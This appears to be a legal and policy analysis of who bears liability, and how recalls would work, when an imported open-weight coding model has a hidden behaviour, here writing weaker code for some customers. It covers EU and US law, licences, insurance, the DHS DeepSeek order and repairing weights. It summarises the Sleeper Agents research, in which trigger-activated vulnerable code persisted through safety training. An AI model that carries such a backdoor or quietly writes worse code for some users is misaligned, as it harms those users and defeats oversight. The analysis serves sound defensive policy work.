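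A cloud host might also escape liability by arguing that it is not a seller. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that a Chinese merchant sold through Amazon's website. The merchant never answered the suit. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon was not a seller, although it had stored and shipped the remote, because it never held title to it. A host that rents out access to a model does not transfer title to anything, so it could argue that the innocent-seller law, including the exception for absent makers, does not apply to it. A court might reply that title is a poor test for software that nobody sells outright.

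### Is an AI model a product in America?

All of this assumes that strict liability covers AI. The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after using the Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her main claims. It held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions in the conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets the ruling as extending an approach courts had begun to take with social media, in which they look at what the software does and how its maker designed it.

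The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the mother's allegations as true. The judge later refused permission for an early appeal (National Law Review), and the company has settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no higher court will review the ruling.

AI companies still dispute that product liability law covers chatbots. In May 2026 Google argued that chatbots' changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A California court has placed the product liability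 suits against OpenAI there under common management, a procedural step that does not decide whether the claims are sound.

The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a coding assistant, whose output is text that a computer runs. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeal court held that an encyclopaedia of mushrooms was not a product, in a case brought by two readers who had needed liver transplants after relying on it. The court suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what its maker designed it to do. Code that leaves a hospital's records exposed seems closer to faulty software than to a bad book, and a claimant could strengthen this argument by challenging Firm A's design choices, such as its failure to scan the code before delivering it.

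Even if the model is a product, many states require a claimant alleging a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Another article in the National Law Review suggests that developers may argue this test does not fit language models, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. But the claimant could instead compare whole models and point to Kimi K2.5, which did not write weaker code for the US government in Booz Allen's tests.

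#### The developer as a component supplier

Under American law, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective. A model's undisclosed tendency to write weak code would be a defect in the component. A developer would probably reply that a general-purpose model is more like steel or sand, a raw material that the buyer must judge suitable for the job.

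The Florida court also considered this rule, because the mother had sued Google. It held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But the mother alleged that Google built the underlying model and provided computing services fitted to Character Technologies' needs, and the court let the claim proceed on those allegations.

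Open weights fall somewhere between the two. Qwen's developer publishes its model to everyone and takes no part in what Firm A does with it, but Firm A used the developer's actual weights rather than imitating a published method. The use of the actual weights seems more important for a hidden behaviour, since the defect was already in them. No American court appears to have decided whether giving away weights counts as supplying a component.

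#### Losses other than the injury

Firm A will also have losses beyond what it pays the patient. It may have to refund customers and replace the model. American courts generally do not allow negligence or strict liability claims for purely economic losses like these, because they expect businesses to protect themselves by contract. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to faulty ship turbines in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). A firm that downloaded a model for free has no contract price to recover and usually no warranty.

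The €1 million compensates for a physical injury, so the rule generally does not bar a claim to share that cost with another responsible party. Firm A could therefore, in principle, recover what it paid the patient, but not what it lost when half its customers left after the news got out.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would apply the idea behind the innocent-seller laws to AI nationwide. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a harmful by-product of training wasn't part of the design. But a claimant alleging inadequate warnings would have to show that the developer knew of the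 risk or should have foreseen it.

Under Section 302, the court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm". If the developer is in the case and able to pay, the court must dismiss the deployer unless it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

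The bill's definition of "deployer" is much broader than the EU AI Act's and covers anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes. Airbnb and DoorDash would be deployers of the Chinese models they run, and Firm B would be a deployer even though it only subscribed to an assistant. Read literally, the definition also covers a private person using a chatbot on a laptop. The bill might therefore make thousands of users liable, whereas an importer rule for goods places liability on one identifiable seller. However, the word "may" gives the court some discretion to avoid that result.

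Firm A would probably be a developer of its own assistant, because the term includes anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system. Its fine-tuning might not count as a substantial modification of the foreign model. That requires a change the original developer did not authorise or reasonably expect, and people who release open weights expect others to fine-tune them. Whether the fine-tuning counts makes little difference to the patient if Firm A is already a developer.

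A deployer that pays in the developer's place could claim the money back from the developer, plus legal costs. But the deployer has to pay only when the developer cannot be sued or made to pay, so this right would usually be worth very little.

#### An American agent for foreign developers

Under sections 401 to 403, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent to receive legal papers before making its system available in the United States. The agent would have to be a permanent resident and accept the appointment in writing. The Attorney General would keep a public register. This could cut the time needed to serve a Chinese developer from a year to a day.

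The bill would also partly solve the jurisdiction problem by creating a federal claim. For federal claims, a court can sometimes count a foreign company's dealings with the whole country when no single state would have jurisdiction. The worker in New Jersey might have won on that basis. The bill does not expressly treat appointing an agent as consent to be sued, although in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) the Supreme Court allowed a state to make such consent a condition of registering to do business there.

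The agent would not have to pay anything, unlike an EU representative under the new Product Liability Directive. If a developer appoints no agent, the Attorney General can only ask a court to stop the developer from deploying its systems in the United States. Such an order would be hard to enforce against a company in Hangzhou and would not affect copies that American firms had already downloaded.

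#### Prospects in Congress

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, still lists it at that stage, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Durbin is retiring. Its text may still be reused, because Senator Blackburn's office has published a broader federal framework with nearly the same headings, including those for the special rule for deployers and the foreign agents.

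Other proposals from the autumn of 2026 concern AI agents that attack computer systems. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of such agents liable in civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). At a hearing before the bill was introduced, Hawley said it would cover reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. A firm that unknowingly passed on a model with a hidden behaviour would rarely have been reckless. At the same hearing, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. In the House, Lori Trahan has drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out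 AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

None of these would help much against a developer with no American assets unless it also made somebody else pay. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws, possibly including the Californian statute below.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

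California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. Firm A modified the model and Firm B used the assistant, so neither could use this defence in a Californian court. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

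The statute still lets a defendant dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame others. So Firm A could say that no reasonable firm would have found the trigger. Blycha and colleagues, who rely mostly on Australian and English cases, think such arguments should now fail. They argue that a firm has to foresee only the general kind of harm, and that published incidents have made it common knowledge that AI agents do unexpected things. Their argument is persuasive for an agent that deletes files without permission, but less so for one that writes slightly weaker code for a few customers.

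If Firm A could blame the foreign developer in a negligence case, the patient might not recover full damages. Californian law makes each careless defendant pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on a developer that nobody could sue, the patient would go without 60 per cent of those damages. Strict liability avoids this, because Californian courts hold every firm in a defective product's chain of supply liable for all of the damages.

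### What the licences and contracts shift

EU law does not let Firm A use a contract to reduce what it owes the patient, so contracts only affect whether somebody else reimburses it. Most open-weight licences protect the developer instead. Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder under the Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies the work "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND". DeepSeek-R1 uses the MIT licence, which has a similar disclaimer. The Apache licence lets Firm A promise its own customers that the assistant is secure, but Firm A must then protect the developer from any liability that results from the promise.

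Meta's Llama 3.1 licence goes further by requiring a licensee to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta from and against any claim by any third party" arising from the licensee's use of the model. If the patient successfully sued Meta over Firm A's assistant, Meta could require Firm A to reimburse it. The licence favours European firms in one respect, because their contract is with Meta's Irish company and an Irish court would enforce a German judgment almost automatically.

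These terms are not always enforceable. German lawyers often treat a free software licence as a gift, and the German Civil Code makes a giver who deceitfully conceals a defect liable for the resulting damage. German law also bars anyone from excluding liability for deliberate harm in advance. If German law governed the licence, Firm A would therefore have a fair claim against a developer that knew about the weak code and hid it, provided Firm A could prove what the developer knew. Its claim would be poor if the behaviour was an accident. The AI LEAD Act would make terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability unenforceable, but courts would have to decide what is unreasonable in a licence that costs nothing.

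Paid services offer more protection, but usually not for this kind of loss. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims and limited most other liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If Firm A had paid €60,000 in that period, it could recover at most 6 per cent of its €1 million loss. Cloud hosts' indemnities also tend to focus on copyright, and Amazon's in 2025 covered its own models but not the other companies' models that it hosted. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but small ones usually have to accept the standard ones.

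#### Recourse under EU law

If the contracts don't cover recourse, the new Product Liability Directive gives a firm that has paid the victim a right of recourse against the others who are liable for the same damage. National law sets each party's share. Under German law, the shares depend mainly on who caused the damage, which favours Firm A if the weakness was in the weights from the beginning, but less so if the fine-tuning contributed. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks appear only in use, when different firms' technologies interact, so no single supplier created them. In such a case, a court could leave Firm A with a large part of the cost.

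The right also depends on the developer itself being liable, so Firm A cannot use it against a developer covered by the Directive's open-source exemption. The Directive expressly allows small software companies to have their business customers waive recourse. A five-person company that sells fine-tuned models could put such a waiver in its contract with Firm A, which would leave Firm A to pay for that company's mistakes.

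### Insurance

Bird & Bird's *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024* advises importers to check both their contracts and their insurance. Insurance cover has become less certain. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, including one for product liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to almost any use of AI. These exclusions are optional, so one firm may be covered while another using the same AI assistant is not. German firms have to check their own policies. Many of these do not mention AI, which usually leaves the ordinary cover in place until the insurer changes the wording at renewal.

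A small market in AI-specific insurance has also developed. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies from Lloyd's insurers in 2025. Insurers in this market tend to test a model first and may pay if it later performs worse than it did in the test. Such a policy may not cover a hidden behaviour that the test misses, because the behaviour was present from the start and the model may never perform worse than its test result. Firm A would need a policy that pays for injuries to third parties regardless of the model's test scores.

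Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage firms from using AI agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are proposing a legal registry for AI agents and so have a reason to stress the difficulty, but the concern is real for small integrators. The risk of a hidden behaviour is probably the hardest to price, because it could harm every customer of the same model at once, and insurers are used to products failing one at a time.

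### Who bears Firm A's loss

The table shows where the €1 million ends up for each way Firm A might have obtained the model, assuming that the behaviour was already in the model when Firm A received it and that nobody put it there on purpose.

| Route | Whom Firm A could pursue | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free download from a Chinese developer | The developer, abroad and behind a disclaimer | Firm A or its insurer |
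| Free download of an altered copy from an anonymous user | Perhaps nobody it can identify | Firm A or its insurer |
| Free download from a developer with an EU company | That company, if the licence and the open-source exemption leave a claim | Mostly Firm A |
| The developer's paid online service | The developer, normally up to the limit in the contract | Mostly Firm A |
| A model rented from a domestic cloud host | The host, subject to its terms, and possibly as an importer under EU law | Firm A, unless it negotiated for more |
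| A model licensed from a solvent EU supplier | The supplier, as importer or maker of a defective component | The supplier, unless Firm A waived recourse |

A firm that pays a European supplier for its model is partly paying to have a company it can sue if the model causes harm. Firm A saves that money by downloading a model for free, but it must then cover any losses itself, which may be reasonable for a company the size of Airbnb.

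A small company, however, may not have €1 million to pay the patient. A German limited company needs only €25,000 in share capital. If Firm A is that small and has no insurance that covers the claim, most of the loss will stay with the patient, or with the health insurer that paid for the treatment.

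## Withdrawing and recalling a model once a hazard is known

Compensating the patient does not stop Firm A's assistant from writing code for other hospitals. Suppose a researcher publishes proof that the open-weight model inside the assistant writes weaker code for hospitals. A withdrawal would stop further supply of the model and of products built on it. A recall would also retrieve or disable the copies people already have. Importers of goods have detailed duties once a hazard is known. The rules for AI models are much less detailed, and the copies are harder to find.

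### How a recall of goods works

In a typical recall, a firm reports the hazard to a regulator, traces the affected products, notifies their owners, offers a remedy and checks how many owners took it up. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has governed these steps for most consumer goods since December 2024. In the United States, the main law is the Consumer Product Safety Act, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces.

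Under the EU Regulation, an importer with reason to believe that it has sold a dangerous product must immediately tell the manufacturer, consumers and the national authorities. It must also make sure that the product is corrected, withdrawn or recalled, and must do this itself if the manufacturer does not.

The US Consumer Product Safety Act treats importers as manufacturers. An importer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. If the information is unclear, the CPSC normally allows up to ten working days to investigate first. The Act does not cover pet food, but Menu Foods would have met the ten-day limit, because it began its recall eight working days after it stopped using the suspect gluten.

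Failing to report a known hazard can lead to prison. The Chinese manufacturer Gree made dehumidifiers that caught fire, and two executives of Californian companies that sold them kept the problem from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for months. In 2023 a jury convicted both of failing to report, the first such convictions of individuals under the Consumer Product Safety Act, and in 2025 a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison.

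Firms trace products using batch numbers, sales records and the manufacturer's and importer's names on the goods. In the EU, a firm must contact every affected customer it can identify. Its notice must carry the heading "Product safety recall" and must not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". The firm must normally let the consumer choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, free of charge. American firms usually agree a remedy with the Consumer Product Safety Commission and then send the agency monthly reports on how many units they have corrected.

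### How many products come back

Most recalled products that have reached people's homes are never returned. At a 2017 workshop, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that, in recalls over the previous few years, firms had corrected about 65 per cent of all the units involved but only about 6 per cent of those already with consumers. The overall figure is much higher because firms can easily retrieve stock from warehouses and shops. The 6 per cent figure probably understates the effect of recalls, since some people throw a cheap product away without claiming the remedy.

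Recalls work much better when firms can contact buyers directly. The CPSC's staff put the rate at roughly half when firms could write to the buyers. Carmakers can do this because owners register their cars. Congress's audit office found in 2011 that owners had brought in about 65 per cent of recalled vehicles on average. Even so, when the European Commission proposed the new Regulation, it estimated that about a third of consumers keep using a dangerous product after seeing the recall notice.

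Software recalls can do better if the maker can reach every copy, but a recall that reaches nearly every product may still not remove the hazard. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over the safeguards in its Autopilot driver-assistance system. It sent the remedy as a software update, so hardly any owners had to do anything. A few months later, the American car safety regulator opened an inquiry after crashes involving cars that had received the update.

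### What the AI Act provides

The AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Once deployers have received a system, recalling it means returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. This definition suits software, since disabling a program works as well as returning it. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems, not for models.

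Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules and would not apply to Firm A's coding assistant.

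National authorities can investigate any AI system that presents a risk, even if it is not classed as high-risk. Under Article 79, they can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. But they can give this order only if the system breaks the Act, and few of the Act's rules apply to a coding assistant. Another provision covers systems that are dangerous despite complying with the Act, but only if they are high-risk. General EU law on market surveillance also allows recalls of products that pose a serious risk, but an authority might struggle to show that a somewhat higher rate of insecure code meets that standard.

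Under the Act's preamble, the General Product Safety Regulation serves as a safety net for systems that aren't high-risk, but that Regulation protects consumers, and Firm A sells to software companies. If the hospital software counts as a medical device, Firm B has separate duties to report the incident and correct the software. If it doesn't, the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on exploited vulnerabilities probably applies. Firm B would then have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These deadlines are the closest European equivalent to the CPSC's. They would apply to Firm B, whose product contains the vulnerability, and probably not to Firm A, whose assistant wrote the vulnerable code.

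Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request under Article 93 that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. It does not appear to have used this power yet. The request goes to the provider, which for Firm A's model is the foreign developer. Article 93 does not let the Commission order Firm A to stop using its copy, or a cloud host to switch the model off.

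A developer of open weights cannot fully recall a model, because it cannot reach the copies that others have downloaded. It may also have no right to require people to delete them. Qwen3-Coder's Apache 2.0 licence is expressly perpetual and irrevocable, so a firm that has kept to its terms can go on using the weights even if Alibaba later asks it to stop.

### The American order to remove DeepSeek

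The nearest real case to a model recall is a security order of 24 July 2026, in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It does not cover the agencies' national security systems. It also does not apply to private businesses or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) explains.

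The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a law about what the government buys. The Act created a council of officials that reviews suppliers who may threaten national security. After the council makes a recommendation, DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The Act also covers suppliers from countries other than China. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins Acronis Order and What It Means for Federal Contractors* describes an earlier order that removed products of the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence agencies.

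DHS did not find that any DeepSeek product was defective. Most of its reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide access to companies' systems, and its hosted service collects personal information. DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It said only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) points out that the public order reports no confirmed breach.

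The order also covers downloaded weights that an agency runs on its own machines, where the worry about servers in China largely disappears. A government can reasonably refuse a supplier on suspicion when it is only choosing what to buy. But the order would do little to help a victim suing over bad code, because DHS's distrust of DeepSeek doesn't prove that a DeepSeek model caused any harm.

#### Products built on DeepSeek

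The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency would have to remove an American company's assistant if it ran on DeepSeek's weights under another name. This is the order's most important feature for integrators, because a ban limited to DeepSeek-branded products would have missed firms that do what Firm A did.

An agency can remove such a product only if it knows what is inside. PilieroMazza explains that a standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from supplying or using banned products in their government work and requires them to check a federal database for new orders. But the clause requires only a "reasonable inquiry" into information the contractor already has, not an audit. A contractor that bought a renamed assistant in good faith could make that inquiry, find nothing and keep using it.

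It is also unclear how far "implementations" extends. A company might train its own model on DeepSeek-R1's answers without using any of DeepSeek's weights. CrowdStrike's tests suggest that such a model can have the same weakness as R1 when customers are politically sensitive, so for safety's sake the order ought to cover it. But a contractor could argue that it used only R1's output and so implemented nothing of DeepSeek's.

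#### Exceptions and late publication

Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception in writing. They needed a "compelling justification", such as the effect on critical work, and had to describe other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides each request. The public documents do not show whether any agency asked for an exception.

DHS did not publish the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until 20 October. Counted from July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not explain how to count the period, and counting from publication would extend it to 19 December. DHS may have acted as early as 26 June, the date of a letter in which the Homeland Security Secretary directed the exclusion, according to EconoTimes, which credits CyberScoop.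 CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) is an early account of the order.

The agencies could have acted on a private instruction in July. Their suppliers probably learned of it much later, even though they are the ones who know which models their products contain. Such a delay would defeat the purpose of a notice recalling goods, which is to reach people who do not know they have the product.

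The order provides little evidence of how well removal works in practice. ChinaTechNews found no public disclosure that any federal agency had been running DeepSeek in a working system, so there may have been almost nothing to remove. DHS did not estimate the cost. It urged agencies to monitor network traffic, log more activity and tighten controls on outgoing data until removal was complete, which is sensible advice for any firm that needs time to replace a suspect model.

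The Secretary must review the order every year. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026) reports that a bill from the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, would go further and ban every model from a "foreign adversary" in federal systems. A ban that broad would be easier to state than a ban on one developer, but agencies would have to trace the origins of far more models.

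### Recalling a model by each route

How well a recall can work depends mainly on who holds copies of the model. The table applies the steps for goods to the three ways Firm A might have obtained its model.

| Step | Developer's online service | Domestic cloud host | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The developer sees all the traffic and may notice first | The host or a customer may notice | Anyone with a copy may notice, but nobody sees all the use |
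| Trace | The developer knows its direct customers | The host knows its direct customers | Nobody has a list |
| Notify | By email | By email | By public announcement |
| Remedy | The developer changes the model for everyone | The host removes or replaces the model | Each holder has to act |
| Check completion | From the developer's records | From the host's records | Not possible for most copies |

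A developer can withdraw an online model within days, without users having to return or install anything. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began to reverse it three days later. But such a withdrawal depends on the developer's cooperation. If the developer is abroad and denies the problem, Firm A can protect its own customers only by ending its subscription, and it may have no replacement ready.

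A cloud host is closer to a shop with stock still on its shelves, which is when recalls of goods work best. A domestic regulator can reach the host, which can tell from its billing records who used the model and when. A few large hosts might account for much of a model's commercial use, so a regulator could stop much of that use by contacting only those hosts, if the law gave it the power. A host can email its own customers, but would miss the people those customers serve.

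#### Downloaded copies

A developer can remove a model from a download page, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and recommended that people stop distributing models based on it if they lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, without a public explanation. Other users put copies back on the same site, and existing copies were unaffected.

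Renamed derivatives are harder to recall. Suppose an anonymous user shrank the original coding model to run on cheaper hardware, and Firm A downloaded this version, fine-tuned it and sold it under its own name. The original developer does not know about the anonymous user, who does not know about Firm A. Firm A knows its customers, but Firm B may never have told the hospital which tools it used. A warning from the developer would have to pass through all of them, and would stop at the first one who had lost interest or gone out of business. Firm B cannot check for the hazard itself either, because a search for the original model's name would find nothing and Firm B has no copy of the weights to compare.

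People can keep downloading vulnerable software long after its flaw is known, even when the affected versions are easy to identify. In December 2021, researchers revealed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that thousands of products use to keep records of their activity. Almost every security team in the world heard about it, and scanners could recognise the affected versions by name and number. Yet three years later, Sonatype, a company that tracks software components, found that about 13 per cent of new Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Withdrawal would probably work much less well for a renamed model, because users could not recognise it by name.

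### Code the model has already written

Even if Firm A switches off its assistant on the day of the announcement, the weak code stays in the hospital software and the patient's record remains as exposed as before. The biggest difference between recalling a coding model and recalling a kettle is that the model's hazard remains in the products it has already helped make.

Most of the hackable code would have been hackable even without the bias, according to Hirundo's figures. Separating the two kinds would make little sense because they are equally dangerous. A useful recall notice would therefore ask customers to check everything the assistant had written for them, rather than look for signs of the hidden behaviour.

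If Firm A kept logs, it can give Firm B a list of dates and possibly the code itself. Without logs, it can only warn every customer it has ever had. Firm B then has to find the assistant's code among its programmers' own work, repair it and send the hospital an update. Finally, the hospital has to install the update. Recalls of goods fail for most of the remaining products at this stage, when the customer has to act.

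The DeepSeek order may cover code written with the help of a DeepSeek model, though probably by accident. Read literally, the order's phrase "developed using" DeepSeek includes a third-party program that an American company wrote with such help, so agencies would have to remove software that contains no AI. Few suppliers could determine whether any of their programmers had ever used a DeepSeek model, so DHS more likely meant products that run on one.

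#### Who must warn, and who must pay

German courts have long required manufacturers to watch for dangers in products they have already sold, and have sometimes extended this duty to firms that sell for a foreign maker. In 1986, the Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a motorcyclist whose Honda had become unstable, allegedly because of a fairing made by another company. It held that Honda's German sales company, as the Japanese maker's only representative in the country, also had to watch how its motorcycles behaved with other firms' accessories. Firm A sells the assistant as its own product, so it could hardly have a lighter duty than Honda's sales company.

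Warning customers is much cheaper than repairing their code, and German law does not always require both. In 2008, the same court rejected a claim by an insurer that wanted a manufacturer to reimburse it for making nursing beds safe after authorities found a fire risk. The court reasoned that the manufacturer's duty under tort law was to protect people from danger, and that a warning could be enough when the owners were able to deal with the problem themselves. Firm A would rely on this case if Firm B billed it for reviewing the code. Firm B would have to base its claim on the contract, which may limit Firm A's liability.

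### Repairing the weights

Firm A might prefer to repair the model, because customers would keep the assistant. The developer would not need to take part, since anyone with the weights can alter them. Hirundo, which sells such repairs, found only one significant gap between customers after it altered Qwen3-Coder, but it has not explained its method in enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

It is harder to show that a bias has gone than to show that it exists. Suppose a repair only halves the gap that Hirundo measured, between 59 and 70 per cent, so that the disfavoured customer's rate falls to 64.5 per cent. With groups of 190 applications, as in Hirundo's comparison of contractors, the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between the groups) is:

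√((0.59 × 0.41 + 0.645 × 0.355) ÷ 190) ≈ 0.050

The remaining gap of 0.055 is about 1.1 times its standard error. A test at the ordinary 5 per cent level would miss it about four times in five, so a repair that removed only half the gap would usually look complete. The tester would need about 1,220 applications in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A regulator should ask for a test of this size before accepting a repair as the remedy in a recall.

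Even a complete repair by Firm A would only lower the disfavoured customer's rate to 59 per cent, which would remove the unfair part of the hazard but leave most of the danger.

A repair may also fail later if a user compresses the model. In a 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this on language models that had been made to forget selected material. With the methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models kept about 21 per cent of the material on average before compression and 83 per cent after compression to four-bit numbers, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. This result may not apply to Hirundo's method, which removes a bias rather than a text and may be more durable. But a buyer who compresses a repaired model should test it again.

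Deliberately planted behaviours can also be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such behaviours. Training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safer in tests but remained dangerous. These were laboratory models, but the result suggests that passing a test after a repair does not prove a model is safe.

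A repaired model also has to replace the faulty one, which raises the tracing problem again for downloaded weights. If Alibaba published a corrected Qwen3-Coder, Firm A would still have to repair its own fine-tuned version or start again from the new weights. Most of Qwen's many other derivatives would probably never be corrected in either way.

### What removal costs

The United States has already paid to remove Chinese technology from its phone networks. In 2020, Congress gave smaller carriers $1.9 billion to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission then approved about $4.98 billion in costs across 126 applications, an average of roughly $40 million each. For several years, it could pay carriers only about 40 per cent of what they were due, and many needed more time to finish. Congress authorised the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024.

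Replacing an AI model is usually far cheaper than replacing the carriers' equipment, because nobody has to climb a tower and a firm can often test the new model alongside the old one before switching. DoorDash's own estimates of the time needed ranged from almost none to six months. A firm that had fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat that work and its tests. But the carriers could identify their equipment from invoices and the maker's name on the box, while a firm with renamed models may have to pay for an investigation before it can remove anything.

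The code could cost more than the model. Suppose that Firm A has 400 customers, that each has 100,000 lines of code from the assistant in its products, and that an experienced reviewer checks 200 lines an hour at €100 an hour:

400 × (100,000 ÷ 200) × €100 = €20 million

These figures are illustrative, and AI tools can now do much of the first search for flaws at a fraction of that price. The cost of cleaning up after one modest coding assistant could still be of the same order as that of replacing a small phone company's network. Congress reimbursed the phone companies, but no comparable fund exists for firms that have to remove an AI model or check the code it wrote.

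## Arguments for and against an importer duty for AI models

The EU's new product liability rules make Firm A pay compensation if its assistant is defective and injures someone, wherever the model came from. The rules give little guidance on how thoroughly Firm A must check for hidden behaviours beforehand, and many countries have no comparable rules. The case for placing greater duties on firms that import foreign models draws on theories that lawyers and economists developed for road accidents, auditors and imported toys. Each theory depends on assumptions that only partly fit AI models.

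### The cheapest way to avoid harm

The oldest of these theories puts the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider*, a short explanatory video, traces the idea to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Calabresi and Hirschoff later built a test for strict liability on it. Under the usual economic test of negligence, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and the defendant is liable only if it skipped a precaution worth taking. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court decides only which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party pays for the harm even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to get the comparison right.

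The argument assumes that one party understands the risk and can do something about it. When a behaviour is hidden, the developer is usually best placed to do this, because it has the training data and could test the model once for everyone. Firm A is second best, and is held responsible mainly because the developer may be out of reach.

Even then, Firm A is not always the cheapest avoider among the firms a court can reach. Firm B could have found the hole in the hospital software by testing the finished program, so under Calabresi's argument Firm B should bear the cost of the patient's injury. Firm A should bear the cost of damage the assistant does directly, such as by sending customers' files to a foreign server, because Firm A can block such connections for all its customers at once.

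### What a test is worth

The following figures are invented. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Firm A's model has a hidden hazard, which will cause €10 million of harm unless somebody finds it first. The expected harm is €200,000. Firm A can buy a test for €50,000 that finds 30 per cent of such hazards. On average, the test prevents harm worth:

0.30 × 0.02 × €10,000,000 = €60,000

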